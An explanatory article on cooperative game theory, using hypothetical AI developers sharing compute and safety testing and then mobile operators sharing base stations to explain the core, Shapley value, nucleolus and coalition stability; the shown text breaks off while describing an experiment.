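# Which coalitions of AI developers sharing compute or safety testing would hold together? What cooperative game theory predicts

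## What makes a coalition stable?

Cooperative game theory studies how players with separate interests form groups and divide what they gain by acting together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists and political scientists have since applied the cooperative branch to markets and parliaments, and engineers have used it to work out whether mobile phone companies will keep sharing base stations.

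The same question arises for AI developers, the companies and institutes that train advanced AI models. Three of them could save money by sharing compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. They could also save money by sharing safety testing, including the staff, tests and machines needed to measure a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour. If the three save more together than apart, will all three stay in the coalition?

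A coalition of three developers won't necessarily hold together, because two of them may do better without the third. Whether they do depends on what every smaller group could obtain by itself.

### Players, coalitions and values

The players are three developers, A, B and C. A coalition is a group of players that act together under an agreement, and the grand coalition contains all the players. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure by acting together. The figures below are invented, and the unit could be ten million dollars saved per year.

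| Coalition | Value v(S) |
|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A, B and C | 9 |

A single developer saves nothing because it has nobody to share with. A is the most useful partner and C the least.

This game is superadditive: when two coalitions with no member in common merge, the merged coalition is worth at least as much as the two were worth apart. Here A and B together are worth 6, C alone is worth 0, and all three together are worth 9. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual reason for expecting superadditivity: the members of a large coalition can always go back to doing what they did before. This reasoning holds only if cooperation takes little or no money or work. A merger that needs a year of legal work and engineering may leave its members worse off.

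The example also has transferable utility, meaning that the members of a coalition can divide its total however they like, usually by paying one another. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes money as the means of transferring payoff between players at a one-to-one rate. Game theorists call utility non-transferable when players cannot pass it on this way. *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games using Agent-Based Modeling* (2020) gives the example of the joy of admission to an exclusive club, which the new member cannot give to anyone else. Developers can transfer the savings from a lower electricity bill to one another, but they mostly cannot transfer what an engineer learns from working beside a partner's testing team.

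### The core

Suppose the three developers form the grand coalition and agree to give A 2, B 3 and C 4. A and B together receive 5. They could leave, get 6 as a pair and share the extra 1, so the agreement will not last. Game theorists say the coalition of A and B blocks this division.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. Writing a, b and c for the three payments, a division of the 9 units is in the core if it satisfies all of these conditions:

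- a + b + c = 9
- a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, c ≥ 0
- a + b ≥ 6
- a + c ≥ 5
- b + c ≥ 4

In general, the payments must add up to the value of the grand coalition, and the members of every coalition S must together receive at least v(S).

Because the total is 9 and A and B must together receive at least 6, C can receive at most 3. By the same subtraction, B can receive at most 4 and A at most 5. Each limit equals what the player adds to the other two, so a player who asks for more gives the others a reason to continue as a pair. On a graph, the core is a triangle with corners at (5, 4, 0), (5, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 3), where each triple lists the payments to A, B and C. An equal split of 3 each is only just in the core, because A and B together receive exactly the 6 they could get by leaving.

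One of those corners gives C nothing, although A and B would lose 3 units without C. That division is still stable because C has no better offer from anyone. Serrano describes a more extreme case, a parliament of 100 seats in which one party holds 90 and five parties hold 2 each. The only division in the core gives everything to the large party, so a division can be stable in this sense without being fair.

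Francis Edgeworth described the core in 1881, before game theory existed, under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies rediscovered it in the 1950s. According to Serrano, we should not expect a division outside the core to survive when any group of players is free to meet and make its own arrangement.

### When a core exists

Suppose the value of the grand coalition falls from 9 to 7, perhaps because a three-way arrangement is slow to run, and nothing else changes. The game is still superadditive. All three developers together still save more than any pair does, so a planner who cared only about the total would keep them together. But under any division of the 7 units, some pair would save more by leaving.

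To see why, add up the three conditions on the pairs. The left-hand sides contain each payment twice, so

2(a + b + c) ≥ 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

The three payoffs must therefore total at least 7.5, but there are only 7 units to divide. Nine units would be enough. With exactly 7.5, the core is a single point, at which A receives 3.5, B 2.5 and C 1.5.

An empty core is easiest to picture as an endless cycle of offers. Suppose A and B pair up and take 3 each. C then offers A 3.5 of the 5 that A and C are worth together, and keeps 1.5. B, now alone, offers C 2 of their joint 4. That leaves A alone, so A wins B back by offering 3, and the cycle restarts. Proposing that all three join and share the 7 does not stop the cycle, because under any split some pair could get more on its own. Serrano calls an empty core a situation of strong instability. Knowing that the core is empty is not enough to predict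 which pair will form or how long it will last.

The sum of the pair values, halved, is one instance of a general test. Olga Bondareva published it in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley, who had found it independently, in 1967. Saad and colleagues explain it as a timetable. Each player has one unit of time to distribute among coalitions, and a coalition that runs for half the time earns half its value. In the example, A could spend half the year with B and half with C, while B and C spend the remaining half of their time with each other. Everyone is fully occupied, and the earnings are 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.5. A game is balanced if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition does. In symbols, give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The game is balanced if, for every choice of such weights,

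the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions ≤ v(N),

where N is the grand coalition. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game with transferable utility has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced.

Half of the proof is short. If a division is in the core, every coalition receives at least its value. If we multiply each coalition's receipts by its weight and add the results, the total is v(N), because each player's weights sum to 1 and so each payment counts exactly once. Since no coalition's value exceeds its receipts, no timetable can earn more than v(N). For the other half, Bondareva used the duality of linear programming, according to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025). The smallest total payment that would give every coalition at least its value equals the most that any timetable could earn. So if the grand coalition earns at least as much as the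 best timetable, it can pay every coalition at least its value.

In a superadditive game with three players, only the half-and-half timetable needs checking. Larger games have more complicated timetables. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) gives a four-player example in which player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the others, and players 2, 3 and 4 spend their remaining two thirds as a trio. The number of coalitions also grows quickly. Ten players can form 1,023, and each coalition imposes a condition on the payments.

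Shapley and Shubik also point out that a grand coalition can have a core while a smaller coalition inside it has none, so one player's departure can destabilize those who remain. In their example, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, any three of the four players are worth 1, and all four are worth 2. Giving each player one half satisfies every coalition. If player 4 withdraws, the other three have only 1 unit to share, and any pair of them can get that much without the third, so every split leaves some pair able to do better on its own.

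Narrowly failing the test matters less if leaving is expensive. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a relaxed version of the core, the ε-core, in which the members of any coalition may together receive up to ε less than they could secure on their own. When the grand coalition is worth 7, the smallest ε that works is one third, with payments of about 3.33, 2.33 and 1.33. Each pair then receives one third of a unit less than it could secure by leaving. If leaving costs a pair at least that much in new contracts and equipment, all three members stay.

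### Choosing one division

The core of the original game, with its 9 units, contains infinitely many divisions, and the developers have to settle on one. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which pays each player its average added value over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Three players can join in six orders:

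| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Shapley derived this rule from four fairness requirements. The payments should add up to the whole value of the grand coalition. Players who contribute the same to every coalition should receive the same payment, and a player who never adds anything should receive nothing. The last, more technical requirement is that when two games are added together, each player's payments should add up as well. The average in the table is the only rule that meets all four requirements.

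The payments 3.5, 3 and 2.5 lie in the core. A and B receive 6.5 against the 6 they could secure alone, A and C receive 6 against 5, and B and C receive 5.5 against 4. The Shapley value is not always in the core. If the grand coalition were worth 8 instead of 9, the core would still be non-empty, but the Shapley value would pay A and B only about 5.83 and they would leave. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) proves that, in a superadditive game with three players, checking the pair that gains most by cooperating is enough to determine whether the Shapley value is in the core. Here that pair is A and B, and the Shapley value is in the core once the grand coalition is worth at least 8.25.

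A game is convex if each player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corners, so it always lies in the core. The example is not convex, because A adds 6 when it joins B but only 5 when it joins B and C together. The grand coalition would have to be worth at least 11 for the game to be convex, but the Shapley value is already stable at 8.25.

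Convexity is therefore a sufficient but demanding condition. Dehez and Pacini calculated that, among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core, 30% are convex and 64% have their Shapley value in the core. They treated all possible pair values as equally likely, so the percentages describe the space of possible games and are only weak evidence of how often real alliances fall into each class.

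The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint, or excess, is its value minus what its members receive, so it is negative when they receive more than they could get by leaving together. In the example, the complaint of A and B is c − 3, that of A and C is b − 4, and that of B and C is a − 5. These add up to −3 whatever the division, so the largest cannot fall below −1, and it reaches −1 only when all three are equal. That gives payments of 4, 3 and 2 to A, B and C, with every pair 1 unit better off than it would be by leaving. Under the Shapley value, A and B were only 0.5 better off, so the nucleolus shifts half a unit from C to A.

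Saad and colleagues note that the nucleolus always exists, is unique, and lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. The Talmud divides an estate of 200 among three widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300 by giving them 50, 75 and 75, and the nucleolus of the corresponding game gives the same division.

The nucleolus gives a partnership a better guarantee against members leaving, while the Shapley value is easier to defend as a reward for contribution. Neither predicts what people will agree to. Gemp and colleagues cite behavioural studies in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divide payments, which fits Serrano's view of the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness.

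### Players who move one at a time

In the games described so far, players could bargain over how to divide a coalition's value. In a hedonic game, each player cares only about which group it belongs to, and players cannot pay one another to join or stay. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced the idea in 1980. An outcome is a partition, which sorts all the players into separate groups. It is Nash-stable if no single player would rather move to another existing group or be alone.

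The example becomes a hedonic game if every coalition has to split its value equally. In the version where the grand coalition is worth 7, each developer receives about 2.33 from it. In pairs, A and B would receive 3 each, A and C 2.5 each, and B and C 2 each. The grand coalition is Nash-stable, because Nash stability covers only individual moves and a developer who leaves alone gets zero. But it is not in the core, because A and B would both gain by leaving together.

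Suppose A and B do walk out. C would like to join them, since 2.33 is better than nothing, so the new arrangement is not Nash-stable. It may last anyway. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes Nash stability from individual stability, under which a newcomer needs the consent of the group it wants to join. A and B refuse, because admitting C would reduce each of their shares from 3 to 2.33. C can't tempt A away either, because the equal split limits C's offer to 2.5. This game had no stable outcome under free bargaining, but the fixed equal split produces one that excludes C.

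Under what Bullinger and colleagues call contractual Nash stability, a player instead needs permission from the group it is leaving. Rules about consent can change the outcome even when preferences stay the same. Suppose A wants to work with B, but B wants to avoid A. If neither joining nor leaving needs permission, no arrangement lasts, because B leaves whenever they are together and A follows whenever they are apart. If only joining needs permission, the two stay apart, and if only leaving does, they stay together once they have joined.

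A Nash-stable partition always exists if each player's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each partner and any two players value each other equally. Bullinger and colleagues credit this result to Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). The result can fail when groups have both a minimum and a maximum size.

### What the core takes for granted

Using the core to predict an alliance means accepting several assumptions, and the definition hides them well.

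Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the feature that separates it from non-cooperative game theory, and mentions contracts as the usual way to make agreements binding. The conditions on a, b and c cover a group that leaves openly and makes a new agreement elsewhere, but not a developer that stays in the pool, takes its share of the savings and quietly withholds the chips it promised.

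The theory usually assumes that everyone knows what each coalition is worth. Serrano notes that it mostly takes each coalition's possible payoffs as given. If A and B wrongly believe that they are worth 8 as a pair, they will turn down the combined 6.5 that the Shapley value offers them and leave, but they will get only 6. A division in the core of the true game can still fail to hold a coalition together if the players misjudge the values.

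The model also assumes that a coalition's value, v(S), does not depend on what outsiders do. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) gives the original economic interpretation of v(S) as the amount that the members of S can obtain whatever the remaining players do. If A and B can get 6 without C, they can get it whatever C does next. This is a strong assumption for companies that sell competing products. Saad and colleagues give a five-player example in which the value of a coalition of players 1, 2 and 3 depends on whether players 4 and 5 have also formed a coalition. A single number for each coalition is then not enough, and Gutierrez and colleagues had to redefine the core before they could use it in such games.

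## Why do models of base-station sharing predict that all operators will cooperate?

Cooperative game theory is easier to apply to mobile phone networks than to most industries, because engineers can calculate the value of each coalition from electricity use and equipment prices. The companies that run these networks, called operators, connect phones through base stations, which are radio sites that each serve the area around them. In a city, several operators usually cover the same streets with separate base stations, and they could save money by running fewer.

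### Electricity at night

Operators build enough capacity for the busiest hours, so much of it is idle at night. Magalhães, Bayhan and Heijenk, who analysed data from three Dutch municipalities, link this spare capacity to higher energy use and operating costs. A base station with no users still needs power for cooling and power-supply equipment. Koutitas, Iosifidis and colleagues (2015), in *Greening the Airwaves With Collaborating Mobile Network Operators*, estimated that an operator with 5,000 large and 5,000 small base stations spends about $8 million a year on electricity.

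In the arrangement studied, some operators switch off their entire networks in an area during quiet hours. Their customers then roam, meaning they connect through another operator's base stations. Customers should not notice the change.

The power use of a base station has two parts:

power = idle power + (power per user × number of users)

Koutitas and colleagues set the power use of a large station at 450 watts when idle plus 3 watts per user, and that of a small station at 32 watts plus 0.7 watts per user. A station that is switched off uses no power. A large station with 20 users therefore uses 510 watts, and two such stations use 1,020. If one of them serves all 40 users and the other is switched off, the total falls to 570 watts. The 450 watts saved are the idle power of the second station.

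### From watts to a coalitional game

To calculate a coalition's worth, the model first finds which of its networks should stay on in each period to serve every user with the least electricity, without exceeding any network's capacity. Koutitas and colleagues give a quick method. For each operator, they divide the network's idle power by its capacity and add the extra power needed per unit of traffic. They assign as much traffic as possible to the operator with the lowest result, then to the next lowest, until every user has service. This can leave one network on for only part of the period. If every network must be on or off for the whole period, the operators need a slower, exact search, which they have time for because they plan these schedules days or weeks ahead.

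The value of a coalition is the cost its members save:

v(S) = the members' costs when each works alone − their lowest possible joint cost

Suppose three operators have one station each, and the stations use 200, 400 and 800 watts when idle. Each operator has 20 users, serving each user takes another 3 watts, and any one station has room for all 60 users.

| Coalition | Power when separate (watts) | Power when sharing (watts) | v(S) |
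|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 720 | 320 | 400 |
| 1 and 3 | 1,120 | 320 | 800 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,320 | 520 | 800 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1,580 | 380 | 1,200 |

When all three cooperate, only operator 1's station stays on. The Shapley value gives operators 1 and 2 savings of about 333 watts each and operator 3 about 533. Every pair receives more than it could save by leaving, so this division is in the core.

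The operators divide the savings through roaming fees. Operator 1 uses 120 watts more because it now serves everyone, so it needs fees worth about 453 watts to end up 333 ahead. Operator 2 uses 460 watts less and pays operator 1 fees worth about 127. Operator 3 uses 860 less and pays fees worth about 327. Koutitas and colleagues calculate the fees for their larger model in the same way, as the difference between an operator's Shapley share and the change in its own electricity bill.

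A stable division always exists when a single station has room for everyone. Operator 1 could keep paying for its own idle power while the others paid only for the electricity that their users add. Operators 2 and 3 would then save 400 and 800 watts, and operator 1 would save nothing. No group could do better by leaving, because a group without operator 1 would have to run a station that uses more idle power, and a group with operator 1 would still have to cover the same 200 watts. This explains much of why the models predict full cooperation. When there is plenty of spare capacity, an extra member brings another station that can be switched off and takes up little capacity that the others need.

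Koutitas and colleagues make the stronger claim that the game is always convex, which would guarantee that the Shapley value lies in the core. This is wrong in general, since in the example operator 2 adds 800 watts to operator 3 but only 400 to operators 1 and 3 together. The core can also be empty when networks are half full and each must be fully on or off.

### How much three operators would save

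Koutitas and colleagues simulated a week of traffic for three operators with equal numbers of users. The operators had similar networks but different equipment, with idle loads of 200, 400 and 800 watts per station, and electricity cost $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

In the quietest periods, operators 2 and 3 switched off and operator 1 served everyone. Operator 1 sometimes used more electricity than it would have alone, so the scheme needs roaming fees. Most of the roaming customers came from operator 3, whose equipment was the least efficient. At peak hours few customers roamed, because the networks had little room for them. Over the week, cooperation cut total energy use by 40–50%, and one operator's use fell by as much as 74%. The saving was largest when all three took part. Koutitas and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that energy costs could fall by 35–58% in the largest European countries.

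When they varied the equipment, raising the stations' idle power increased the savings considerably, while changing the power per user made almost no difference. The operator with the least efficient stations received the largest Shapley share, as operator 3 does in the example above, because switching off the least efficient station saves the most.

The same result suggests that the incentive to cooperate will weaken as equipment improves. Koutitas and colleagues cite a projection that a large base station built in 2020 would need 700–750 watts at full load but only 120–140 at low load. It could also switch, in about a hundredth of a second, into or out of a sleep mode that uses less than 10 watts. An operator with such stations could achieve much of the saving without a partner.

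### Building a network together

Switching off existing stations affects only costs, whereas building new ones together also affects revenue, because it changes the quality of the service. *Cooperative Infrastructure and Spectrum Sharing in Heterogeneous Mobile Networks* (Cano, Capone and colleagues) models three operators that plan to add small 4G base stations to a 4-square-kilometre area with 20,000 users. Each operator can build alone or share with others. Those that share also pool their spectrum, the radio frequencies they are licensed to use.

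An operator's revenue over ten years is its number of users, times their average data speed, times a monthly price per megabit per second (Mbps), times 120 months. Speed rises with the amount of spectrum and falls as more users share each station. With 100 users per station, the average user gets about 37% of the speed a lone user would. A coalition chooses the number of stations that maximizes its members' total profit, and that profit is the coalition's value.

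A station that pools several operators' spectrum costs more than a single operator's station, but less than a separate station for each operator. At the prices Cano and colleagues list, a station using one 5 MHz licence costs €31,500 over the ten years. A station using three such licences costs €73,200, while three separate stations would cost €94,500. Every customer of the shared network can also use three times as much spectrum.

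Cano and colleagues analysed two versions of the game. In the first, operators can divide the cost of the network however they like, but each keeps the revenue from its own customers, so the best deal an operator can get is to pay nothing towards the network. In the second, operators can also transfer revenue to each other, which makes utility fully transferable. A partner with valuable spectrum can then receive a payment on top of free use of the network.

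The difference matters when one operator would do very well alone. Suppose A's profit alone would exceed its entire revenue from a network shared with B. A would then refuse to share even if B paid for the whole network. If B could also give A some of its revenue, A might accept, provided the two would make at least as much profit together as separately.

The table shows the stable coalitions in five scenarios, which differ in how the operators divide the customers and the spectrum. Prices are in euros per Mbps per user per month, and at prices below €0.54 no operator builds anything.

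| Scenario | Market shares of A, B, C | Spectrum of A, B, C (MHz) | €0.54 | €0.55 | €0.56 | €0.57 | €0.58–3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 5, 5, 5 | none | none | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| 2 | equal | 1.4, 5, 10 | none | BC | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| 3 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 5, 5, 5 | none | none | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| 4 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 15, 0, 0 | AC | AC | AC | ABC | ABC |
| 5 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0, 0, 15 | C alone | BC | BC | BC | ABC |

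At prices of €0.58 and above, the grand coalition is stable in every scenario, with or without revenue transfers. The exceptions all fall within a narrow band of prices at which building a network is barely profitable, and they persist longest as the price rises when one operator owns all the spectrum. In scenario 4, for example, only A has spectrum. At €0.55, A chooses to share with C rather than B, because C has more customers and can pay more of the cost, and B builds nothing. Including B as a third member would add customers and congestion but no spectrum.

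Pooled spectrum also accounts for most of the gain. In scenario 1 at a price of €0.75, each operator earns more than 20 times what it would earn alone, partly because building alone is hardly profitable at that price. Even at €3, it earns about three and a half times as much. In scenario 5, where C gets no spectrum from its partners, sharing raises C's profit by only 23% at €0.75.

### Why market share is a poor rule for dividing costs

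Dividing the cost of a shared network by market share reflects that operators with more customers use it more, but it ignores who supplied the spectrum. In scenario 5 at €0.55, C could build profitably alone. It will share with B only if B pays at least 34.12% of the cost, and B will pay at most 34.13%. B has 30% of the customers and C has 60%, so dividing the cost by market share would charge B one third. C would then earn over €50,000 less than by building alone, so it would leave.

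The rule also leaves the coalition of A and C unstable in scenario 4 at the same price. If they split the cost of their network by market share, C would pay 85.7%. Both would still make a profit, but B could tempt A away by offering to pay more of the cost of a network shared by A and B. C has to pay at least 86.26% to prevent this.

Cano and colleagues recommend the nucleolus instead, which cannot fail in this way because it lies in the core whenever one exists. It also charges an operator less if it contributes more spectrum. At higher prices, many divisions lie in the core, so it is easier to choose one that holds the coalition together. In scenario 1 at €0.75, A can pay from about 25% to 42% of the cost without breaking up the coalition. At €3, A can pay anywhere from nothing to 80%.

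*On Optimal Infrastructure Sharing Strategies in Mobile Radio Networks*, by the same group (Cano, Capone and colleagues), found much less cooperation in a related model. This model always divides the cost by market share and gives each network the same amount of spectrum whether or not operators share the network. With equal market shares, the grand coalition was stable at most prices up to €0.28 but at none from €0.30 upwards. When customers pay more for speed, operators prefer a less crowded network to a cheaper one. The two models also use different costs and levels of user activity, so their prices are not comparable. But they predict opposite effects of rising prices, and the most likely reason is that new partners in the first model bring spectrum and can bargain over how to split the cost.

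### A stable division from prices

*Cooperative Profit Sharing in Coalition Based Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, by Singh, Sarkar and colleagues, gives a more general argument for expecting all operators to cooperate. In its main model, operators pool the base stations and radio channels they already have and serve one another's customers. They can divide each station's time among customers in any proportion.

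One of their examples has three operators. Operator 1 has 5 customers and 2 stations, operator 2 has 2 customers and 3 stations, and operator 3 has 2 customers and 4 stations. A station can serve one customer at a time, and each customer in service brings in 1 unit of revenue.

| Coalition | Customers | Stations | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone | 5, 2 or 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
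| 1 and 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose every customer and every station has a price of one half, and each operator receives the total price of what it brings. Operator 1 receives 3.5 for its seven items, and operators 2 and 3 receive 2.5 and 3. The payments add up to 9, the value of the grand coalition.

No group of operators can gain by leaving. To earn 1 unit, a group needs one customer and one station, and their prices add up to 1. The group therefore cannot earn more on its own than the total price of its customers and stations, which is what it receives by staying. Operator 1 gets the most although it has the fewest stations, because the other two have spare stations and need its customers.

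Singh and colleagues prove that such prices exist in their model even when connections differ in speed and vary over time. Finding the most profitable schedule is a convex optimization problem, so it has a dual, a second problem whose solution gives a price for each limited resource. Each price is the extra profit per unit that the coalition would make from slightly more of that resource. At the best schedule, the prices account for the grand coalition's whole profit. The same prices are also a valid, though perhaps not optimal, solution to the dual problem of any smaller group, so a group paid at these prices receives at least what it could earn on its own. Economists use the same construction in linear production games, which model firms that pool raw materials.

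This proof does not require the game to be convex, which is different from the optimization problem being convex. Singh and colleagues show that their game need not be convex, and that dividing the gains by the Shapley value can break up the coalition. In their example with three operators, any coalition of operator 2 with one or both of the others earns 2 units, and every other coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value gives operator 2 four thirds of a unit and the others one third each. Operators 1 and 2 together receive five thirds, so they would do better to leave and split the 2 units they can earn on their own. The only division in the core gives everything to operator 2. Setting roaming fees by the Shapley value, as Koutitas and colleagues propose, is therefore risky unless someone first checks that the result is in the core.

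The argument from prices may fail when operators must also decide which stations to open, at a fixed cost for each. An operator cannot open half a station, so prices may not account for the whole profit. Singh and colleagues prove that a core exists in two special cases. In the first, customers' locations and channel quality stay fixed, and each station has a single channel. In the second, no customer may take more than a small fraction of any channel's time. Idle power is also a fixed cost of this kind, so their general proof does not establish whether operators will share networks at night.

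### Operators that choose their partners

The models so far concern whether one coalition of all the operators would survive. In *Maximizing Profit in Green Cellular Networks through Collaborative Games*, Anglano, Guazzone and Sereno (2014) let the operators choose their own groups. Each of five operators starts alone with one base station. It compares the payments it would get from every existing group, joins the group offering the most, and may move again later. Each member's payment is its Shapley value in its group's game.

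Joining a group costs each operator $0.01 an hour, to cover the work of transferring users between networks. At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the idle power of one station costs about $0.07 an hour, so two operators that can switch off one of their stations save more than three times the $0.02 an hour they pay to cooperate.

Anglano and colleagues prove that operators' moves between groups end in a Nash-stable arrangement, meaning that no operator can gain by moving alone, though a pair might still gain by leaving together. The final arrangement may contain several separate groups.

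In a simulation using a week of real traffic data, the operators could regroup every hour. Their profits rose by between 12% and 41% with electricity at $0.12, and by between 40% and 481% at $0.24. The operator with the lightest traffic gained most, because it could leave its station off at least about three quarters of the time. The busiest operator gained least and kept its station on more than 90% of the time. The 481% rise was from a very low base, because at $0.24 a station's idle power cost about $0.13 an hour and each user brought in $0.07, so an operator needed two users to cover that cost. When customers wanted different speeds and paid less on average, the gains at $0.12 fell to between 6% and 20%. Gains also fell when the operators regrouped less often.

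### Assumptions behind the prediction

All these models assume that customers don't change operator in response to an agreement. Cano and colleagues explicitly hold market shares fixed in both papers, and in the second they explain that customers usually move because of special tariffs, bundles or brand loyalty, which they do not model. Koutitas and colleagues treat each operator's number of users as known from past statistics. This assumption removes one of the main reasons an operator might refuse a partner. A company that has spent heavily on good coverage may not want to give a rival's customers the same coverage, even for a fee, if some of its own customers would then switch to the rival.

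An example from Singh and colleagues shows that the gain from cooperating can depend on operators being free to leave customers unserved. Two operators each have one station and two customers. Operator 2's customers bring in 2 units per station, and operator 1's bring in 1. Alone, the operators earn 2 and 1. Together they earn 4 by using both stations for operator 2's customers. A stable division pays operator 1 more than it earned alone, but its customers get no service and would presumably soon leave. If each of those customers had a contract guaranteeing the service operator 1 could provide by itself, the joint profit would be 3, the same total the operators earn separately, so they would gain nothing from cooperating.

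The prediction also requires cooperation to cost little or nothing. To show that two groups never lose by merging, Koutitas and colleagues assume that operators need no new equipment and pay no fees to third parties. Anglano and colleagues include a cost, but at $0.01 an hour it rarely matters. None of the models includes the cost of a year of negotiation, or the difficulty of leaving once an operator has taken down its own stations.

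The operators also need to know how much traffic each has and how much each carries for the others. Koutitas and colleagues use expected averages, and suggest lowering the roaming fees if fewer customers roam than planned. Traffic is fairly easy to predict because it follows a daily pattern, and a network can count the users it serves. Singh and colleagues describe a way to calculate the best schedule while operators keep their revenue and cost figures private and exchange only limited information about their stations and customers. It works if every operator follows the procedure honestly.

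Most of the predicted coalitions depend on side payments. In the simulation by Koutitas and colleagues, the most efficient operator would have to pay to serve its rivals' customers if they did not compensate it. Singh and colleagues assume that partners can divide the joint profit in any way. Only Cano and colleagues test a restriction. When each operator keeps its own revenue, their grand coalition still holds at most prices, but the operators can still shift money among themselves by agreeing on who pays for the network.

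Finally, each model gives a coalition the same value whatever the operators outside it do. Cano and colleagues state this explicitly, defining a coalition's profit by how many stations its own members build. Anglano and colleagues assume that an operator judges a group only by its members. This assumption is reasonable for electricity costs, because one operator's bill does not change when two rivals switch off a station. It is harder to defend for revenue. If B and C build a faster network together, A may lose customers to them, so the amount A could earn alone depends on whether B and C cooperate.

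## When do network-sharing coalitions fail to form or break up?

Koutitas and colleagues predicted that all operators would share their networks at night because they believed they had proved the game convex, but their proof contains a mistake. Under their assumptions, a game with three operators can have an empty core, because an operator can only switch capacity on or off in large units.

### The mistake in the convexity proof

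Write C(S) for the lowest cost at which coalition S can serve its customers. Take a larger coalition Q that contains S, and an operator i outside both. The game is convex if adding i raises the larger coalition's cost by no more than it raises the smaller one's:

C(Q with i) − C(Q) ≤ C(S with i) − C(S)

Koutitas and colleagues start from the fact that a larger coalition can always copy a smaller one. The members of S run their networks as they would in S, and the remaining members of Q work alone, at a total cost of J. This gives two true statements:

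- C(Q) ≤ C(S) + J
- C(Q with i) ≤ C(S with i) + J

They then treat the convexity condition as if it followed from subtracting the first statement from the second, but inequalities can't be subtracted this way. If x is at most 10 and y is at most 7, x − y can still be more than 3, because y may be far below 7. Similarly, C(Q) may be far below C(S) + J, because the larger coalition may find something much better than copying.

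A merged coalition can copy what its parts did separately, so the game is superadditive, but its core can still be empty. This happens with three identical operators that each have 1 unit of traffic and a network with a capacity of 2 and an idle cost of 1. The extra electricity per user is the same on every network, so it doesn't affect the savings from sharing.

| Operators sharing | Traffic | Networks switched on | Cost when separate | Cost when sharing | v(S) |
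|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Any two operators can save 1 unit by switching off one of their networks. Three operators can still switch off only one, because their combined traffic does not fit on a single network. An operator therefore adds 1 unit of savings when it joins one other operator but nothing when it joins a pair, so the game is not convex. Some pair can always gain by leaving the three-operator coalition, because preventing this would require payoffs totaling at least 1.5 units and there is only 1 unit to divide.

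### Capacity in large units

The core is no longer empty if one network can carry all the traffic. An operator alone then saves nothing, two sharing a network save 1 unit, and three save 2 units. An equal split gives each of the three operators two thirds of a unit, so every pair receives four thirds, more than the 1 unit it could save by leaving.

It also returns if a network can be on for only part of the period, as the quick method of Koutitas and colleagues allows. The three operators then need one and a half networks and save 1.5 units, exactly enough to give each of them half a unit. This assumes that an operator working alone keeps its network on throughout. If it could also switch off for half the period, sharing would save nothing, and the only division in the core would give everyone zero. Part-time operation also means that a third of the traffic has to wait while only one network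 is on, which is acceptable for a large download but not for a phone call.

With more than three identical operators, a core exists if they all fit on one network or exactly fill several. Suppose one network can serve k operators. A group of exactly k saves k − 1 units, and no other group saves more per member. If there are more than k operators, the grand coalition can match that saving per member only if it leaves no spare capacity on the networks it keeps running. With room for two operators per network, four operators have a core and five do not. Even the four have no reason to form a grand coalition, since two separate pairs would save just as much.

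The shortfall shrinks as the number of operators grows. Twenty-one operators with the same networks would save 10 units but need 10.5 for a core to exist, a shortfall of about 5%. With three operators, the shortfall is a third. National markets usually have closer to three operators than 21.

Operators can also reduce the problem by agreeing on many hours at once. Suppose a single network can serve everyone in one quiet hour, and the networks are half full in another, as in the table. Over the two hours a pair saves 2 units and all three save 3, which is just enough for a core. An agreement covering the whole night can therefore hold together even when a separate agreement for the busier hour would not.

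### What people do when the core is empty

We cannot tell from an empty core which group will form. *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021) reports an experiment on this question with 108 participants. Three identical players could share 300 points as a trio, or two of them could share 260 and leave the third with nothing. The core is empty because giving every pair at least 260 points would take 390 in total.

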